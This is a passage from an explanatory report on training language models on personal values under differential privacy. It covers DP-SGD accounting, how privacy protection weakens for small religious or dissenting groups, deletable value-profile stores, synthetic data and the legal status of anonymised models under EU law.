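These are upper limits, and a real observer would usually learn much less. They hold only if the guarantee covers replacing all of 417's data with anyone else's, or with blanks. If it covers only adding or removing a person, swapping one version of 417 for another takes two steps, so ε doubles and the 5% limit becomes 13%. The guarantee must also protect each whole training example, including the prompt, because every prompt states 417's religion. Finally, the random noise must stay secret. A developer who records random seeds to replay a training run has to guard them, since anyone with them could reconstruct the noise.

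The researchers must also release only one model. If they retrained every month on data that included 417's answers and published each version at ε = 1, the total ε after a year would be 12, and the limit would be over 99.9%.

Finally, the formula holds only if the observer learns nothing about 417 from the other participants. It doesn't count what the model reveals about people like 417, so the care home manager could still guess the cousin's views.

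With a δ above zero, protecting answers separately works even less well. Zhang gives the general conversion for a person with m records:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{person}} = m\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_{\text{person}} = \delta \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} e^{j\varepsilon}$$

If one person contributes 60 answers, each protected at ε = 0.1 and a δ of one in 100,000, that person's δ is already about 0.04. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a real model with an ε of 1.99 per image, but one patient had contributed 124 images. For that patient, ε was 246.96 and δ was far above 1, so the formal guarantee was worthless.

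### How private training works

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). For each small batch of examples, the training program takes these steps:

1. It calculates a separate gradient for each example, which is a list of numbers showing how to change the weights to reduce the error on that example.
2. It clips the gradients, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
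3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C.
4. It updates the weights and adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

In symbols, the program replaces the ordinary sum of the gradients g with

$$\sum_i g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \text{noise}$$

Clipping limits how much any example can contribute, and the noise hides the contribution that remains.

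To protect 417 as a person, the researchers would combine the gradients of all of 417's answers before clipping them. They could also join each person's records into one long training example, as *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* (2026) describes, with a total ε between 0.5 and 10. Both methods are better than converting a per-answer figure into a per-person one afterwards, because such conversions are generally loose, according to *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026). The same paper notes that someone with K records can change a total K times as much as someone with one record, so protecting them takes K times as much noise.

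The developer also has to know which records belong to whom. The university knows this from its participant numbers, but a company training on scraped posts often doesn't. One person may use several accounts, and one account may mention several people, as *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (2026) points out.

### What private fine-tuning costs

Researchers have tested private training on fine-tuned language models and on preference data, with very different results. The first two rows of the table give accuracy at judging how two sentences relate. The next two give the share of test comparisons in which training shifted the model towards the reply people preferred. The last gives the similarity between the model's and people's answers to opinion questions, from 0 to 1.

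| Experiment | ε | What it protects | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor and colleagues, LLaMA-3.2-1B | 5 | One training example | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Noor and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 5 | One training example | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, DP-SGD | 16 | One comparison, including its text | 64% | 55% |
| Jiang and colleagues, their own method | 1 | Which reply the person chose | 64.8% | 63.6% |
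| Qi and colleagues, randomised answers | 5 | One answer | 0.843 | 0.836 |

Noor and colleagues made 9,600 attempts to extract planted email addresses and phone numbers from models trained with DP-SGD and recovered none, not even those repeated 50 times. At ε = 5, the formal guarantee for an item repeated 50 times weakens to ε = 250, which rules out almost nothing, so the observed protection was much stronger than the guarantee. Lowering ε to 3 or raising it to 8 made little difference in their tests. This result does not justify choosing 8, because a cleverer attack might exploit the weaker guarantee.

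Clipping without noise did not reliably prevent extraction. With LLaMA, it kept extraction near zero for details repeated ten times, but every detail repeated 50 times still leaked. With Gemma-3-1B, it raised extraction of details repeated 50 times from 61.7% to 83.3%.

Jiang and colleagues found that a model trained on preference data with DP-SGD learned little about people's preferences even at ε = 16, and that training took six times as long. Their own method adds much less noise. Swapping the chosen and rejected replies changes the gradient along only one direction, so they randomise the training step only along that direction. With ε = 1, the step pushes the model towards the chosen reply 73% of the time and away from it 27%. They scale the steps so that the average step is the same as in ordinary DPO.

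Qi and colleagues used randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s. For a question with K options, the program keeps the true answer with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + K - 1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With four options and ε = 1, it keeps the true answer about 48% of the time. With ε = 5 it keeps it 98% of the time, which explains why the model lost so little quality. At ε = 1, similarity to human opinion fell to 0.748, still better than the 0.686 of the model before fine-tuning.

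The two methods that hide only the answer or choice protect less than they appear to, because they assume that the rest of the example is harmless. In the invented study, the prompt states 417's religion, so hiding the letter that 417 chose would leave the religion exposed. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, some about their values, so those prompts need protection too. Privacy loss also adds up over each person's choices. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, so ε = 1 per choice becomes ε = 67 for that person.

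Better methods may reduce the loss of quality from private fine-tuning. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) adapts a widely used optimiser to private preference training. Wu (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, gets better results by privately fine-tuning only selected parts of a model, but still describes the loss as substantial.

### Why rare views suffer most

Some simple arithmetic shows why privacy is harder to reconcile with pluralism than with learning what the majority thinks. Suppose the researchers publish how many people answered yes to each of the 60 questions, with ε = 0.1 per question. One person can change each count by at most 1. The standard method then adds noise with a standard deviation of

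$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon} = \frac{1.41}{0.1} \approx 14 \text{ people}$$

This noise causes an error of 1.4 percentage points in a count of all 1,000 participants, but an error of 71 points in a count of the 20 members of participant 417's religious group, which makes the smaller count useless. The error is larger because the noise has to hide one person, and one person is a much larger share of a small group. These figures are illustrative and ignore the extra noise needed to hide who belongs to the group.

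Clipping adds to the problem because it tends to shorten the gradients of unusual answers more than those of typical ones. The model assigns unusual answers a lower probability, which tends to make their gradients longer. If a typical answer has a gradient of length 1 and a dissenting one has length 5, a limit of 1 leaves the first unchanged and removes four-fifths of the second. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) discusses research in which underrepresented groups lost the most accuracy under DP-SGD, partly for this reason.

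In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) support this with a mathematical analysis of small image-recognition networks. They prove that the error on rare examples is much larger than the overall error, because clipping shrinks the updates from which a network learns unusual patterns and noise disrupts what is left. They found the same pattern in experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) attributes the unequal harm to clipping, imbalanced data and differences in how easily a network can learn each group's features. Survey answers are very different from images, but small religious groups are at the same disadvantage because they also supply few examples.

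Some of this loss is intended. If 417 is the only person who rejects a teaching, a private model should learn almost nothing from that answer, because learning it would expose 417. But if all 20 members share a belief found nowhere else, the model could represent it without depending on any one of them. The definition allows this because its limit loosens as more people are involved. In practice, the noise may still keep the model from learning the group's belief.

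Researchers have proposed gentler forms of clipping. SoftAdaClip replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth one. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes adjusting the limit during training without letting it fall below a set minimum. This improved accuracy for the worst-served class. Neither method removes the conflict, because a higher limit also requires more noise.

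The study's design probably matters more. If the researchers recruited 200 members of the religious group, the error of 14 people would be 7 percentage points. If they kept 20 members but asked only ten questions, they could allow a privacy loss of 0.6 per question without raising the total above 6, and the error would fall to about 12 points. They should decide how many members to recruit and how many questions to ask before collecting any answers.

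### Keeping views in a store that can be deleted

A system can also look up a person's views when it answers, without training on them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested this with 152 profiles from a survey of Americans. Each profile scores 19 values, such as tradition or achievement, using a 57-item questionnaire. For each request, the system adds to the prompt up to two values that are relevant to the question and important to the user. It also names relevant values that matter little to the user.

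An AI rater scored the values in each reply, and the researchers compared the order of those values with their order in the user's profile. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What the system uses | Correlation with the user's values |
|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.13 |
| Demographic details | 0.13 |
| The whole value profile | 0.29 |
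| Only the values relevant to the question | 0.37 |
| Relevant values plus adapters | 0.52 |

The researchers trained a separate adapter for each value on invented dilemmas, so even the best system was not trained on users' profiles. Selecting a few values from a profile also worked better than supplying all of it, which is consistent with the legal duty to use no more data than necessary.

The benefits may be smaller than they appear from these figures. Human raters found the targeted values only 0.19 points stronger on a six-point scale in the prompt-only version's replies than in ordinary replies. Adding the adapters lowered human ratings of reasoning quality from 4.04 to 3.88 out of 5. The system also worked less well for people who value power or achievement than for people who value care for others.

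A profile can also be plain text that its owner can read and correct. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a model write a short description of each person's values from their past ratings. On four large datasets, the descriptions kept over 70% of the information in those ratings that helped predict new ones. In two of the datasets, assigning each person to one of eight shared profiles worked about as well as writing individual ones. A service could then store a profile number for each user, although eight profiles would probably not represent a group that is 2% of the population well.

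The researchers fine-tuned the model that reads the profiles on ratings from half of the participants, so deleting those people's profiles would not remove what the model learned from them. Deletion would be complete only for the other half, whose data did not affect the weights. A developer who wants complete deletion must keep every user's data out of fine-tuning.

Stored profiles are still sensitive data, because somebody could steal them and conversation logs may repeat their contents. Poole and Jahanbakhsh hold that such profiles should be used only with informed consent that users can withdraw.

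A store is better suited to an assistant that serves its own users than to the invented study, where strangers would query other people's answers. Zhang shows that a guarantee for one reply doesn't limit what a series of replies reveals. If each reply has a guarantee of ε = 1, the total for 100 replies can reach 100, and the best general formula reduces that only to about 84. One system gives every record a fixed privacy budget and stops using the record once the budget runs out. Repeated questions about 417's religious group would exhaust the budgets of its 20 members' records, leaving the system no records to represent them. The system also couldn't show users the answers it relied on, since displaying an identifiable record breaks the guarantee at any ε.

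### Group totals and missing names

Training on group totals keeps individual answers out of the training data, but exact totals can still reveal them. Suppose 13 of the 20 members of participant 417's religious group oppose euthanasia. After 417 withdraws, the researchers publish a corrected total of 12 out of 19. Anyone who knows that 417 withdrew can subtract one total from the other and learn that 417 opposes euthanasia. Adding random noise to the totals would prevent this, but it would also make the total for a group of 20 too inaccurate to be useful. Totals are therefore a good choice for large regions or broad political camps, but not for very small groups.

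Removing names and other identifiers takes less work, and developers often do it first. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, October 2026) shows that this can achieve little. The researchers fine-tuned two open models on 5,000 artificial medical records and 100 planted ones. Each planted record included a made-up drug name, such as "Mabsartinib", and appeared between 1 and 64 times. A drug name isn't a conventional identifier, but it is private information about a patient, much as a belief is about a participant.

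The researchers tested whether each model assigned a high probability to the drug name when given the preceding text and when asked which drug the named patient took. A filter that replaced names, addresses and similar details with placeholders left the drug names in place and gave little protection. For one of the two models, training on the filtered records ranked slightly worse on privacy than training on the original records. DP-SGD with ε = 8 per example protected the drug names well, even after 64 repetitions, but made the models considerably worse at predicting new records.

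A filter would be no better at removing personal beliefs. It could delete participant 417's name from an interview but leave in the account of how they lost their faith.

### Synthetic data

Zhao and colleagues found a better balance by having a language model rewrite every record before training. Simple paraphrasing kept the drug names. When they told the model to replace rare or distinctive details with plausible fictional ones, it replaced the invented drug with a real one, and much less private information leaked. Models fine-tuned on the rewritten records predicted new records nearly as well as models trained on the originals. More capable rewriting models generally protected privacy better. Training on five versions of each record had no advantage over training five times on one version.

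This approach has no formal guarantee, so a developer has to test each dataset. The researchers used another model to score the rewritten records for privacy and quality. The privacy scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the leakage the researchers measured. The quality scores were misleading, because records with higher scores tended to produce less capable models.

Using a model to rewrite unusual details is riskier for value data than for medical records. A model meant to learn about common treatments loses little when a rare drug name is replaced, but a rare belief may be what a pluralistic dataset is meant to preserve. A rewriting model told to replace anything unusual might change one person's dissenting answer to the group's usual one, or the whole group's belief to a more common one. The dataset would then look diverse but misrepresent the people in it. Researchers should compare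 each small group's answers before and after rewriting, preferably with members of the group.

Developers can also generate synthetic data under differential privacy. They can then train any number of models on it without further privacy loss, provided they never return to the original answers. The guarantee is much stronger than that of ordinary rewriting, but the method has the same problem with small groups, and models trained on the synthetic data can't learn a view that is missing from it.

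### Whether a private model is anonymous in law

An erasure request doesn't apply to the weights of an anonymous model. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) argues that anonymizing data satisfies the right to erasure, so developers should protect people before training rather than try to remove their influence later. Differential privacy is the best candidate for this because it protects against attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it protects dissenters as well as it protects typical participants.

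It also limits what the EDPB wants controllers to make insignificantly likely, which is that somebody obtains a person's data from the model. On the question where 417 disagrees with the group, the model gave 417's answer 40% of the time after training with 417's data and 5% without it. With pure differential privacy and ε = 1 for the whole person, the average over training runs could rise from 5% to at most 13.6%, since

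$$0.05 \times e^{1} \approx 0.136$$

With ε = 6, the formula would allow the full 40% (all figures are illustrative).

Even ε = 1 may not be enough, because a neighbour who already thinks there is a 50% chance that 417 belongs to the religious group could in theory become 73% sure. An ε of 0.1 for the whole person would be much stronger evidence of protection, but none of the language-model experiments above produced a useful model at that level. A developer who reports ε = 8 per answer has shown very little about how well any one person is protected.

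Regulators haven't said which value of ε would satisfy them. According to digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB*, the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation don't specify when to use differential privacy. A developer would have to argue that its protection is adequate, using the unit of protection, the total ε and δ over all releases, and tests of the finished model. That argument would cover only the data used in private training. Jiang and colleagues point out that their guarantee does not extend to anything the base model had already learned.

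If a regulator accepted the argument, the university could delete 417's rows, training examples and scores and keep using the model, without retraining it or contacting everyone who had downloaded a copy. That is a considerable advantage for a model whose weights are already public, since they cannot be recalled.

Differential privacy does not make unlawful collection lawful. The university has to collect and store 417's real answers before it can train on them with differential privacy, and each of these steps requires a legal basis and an exception for special-category data. A company that copied the religious group's private forum without either would still have broken the law, however little its model revealed about any member.
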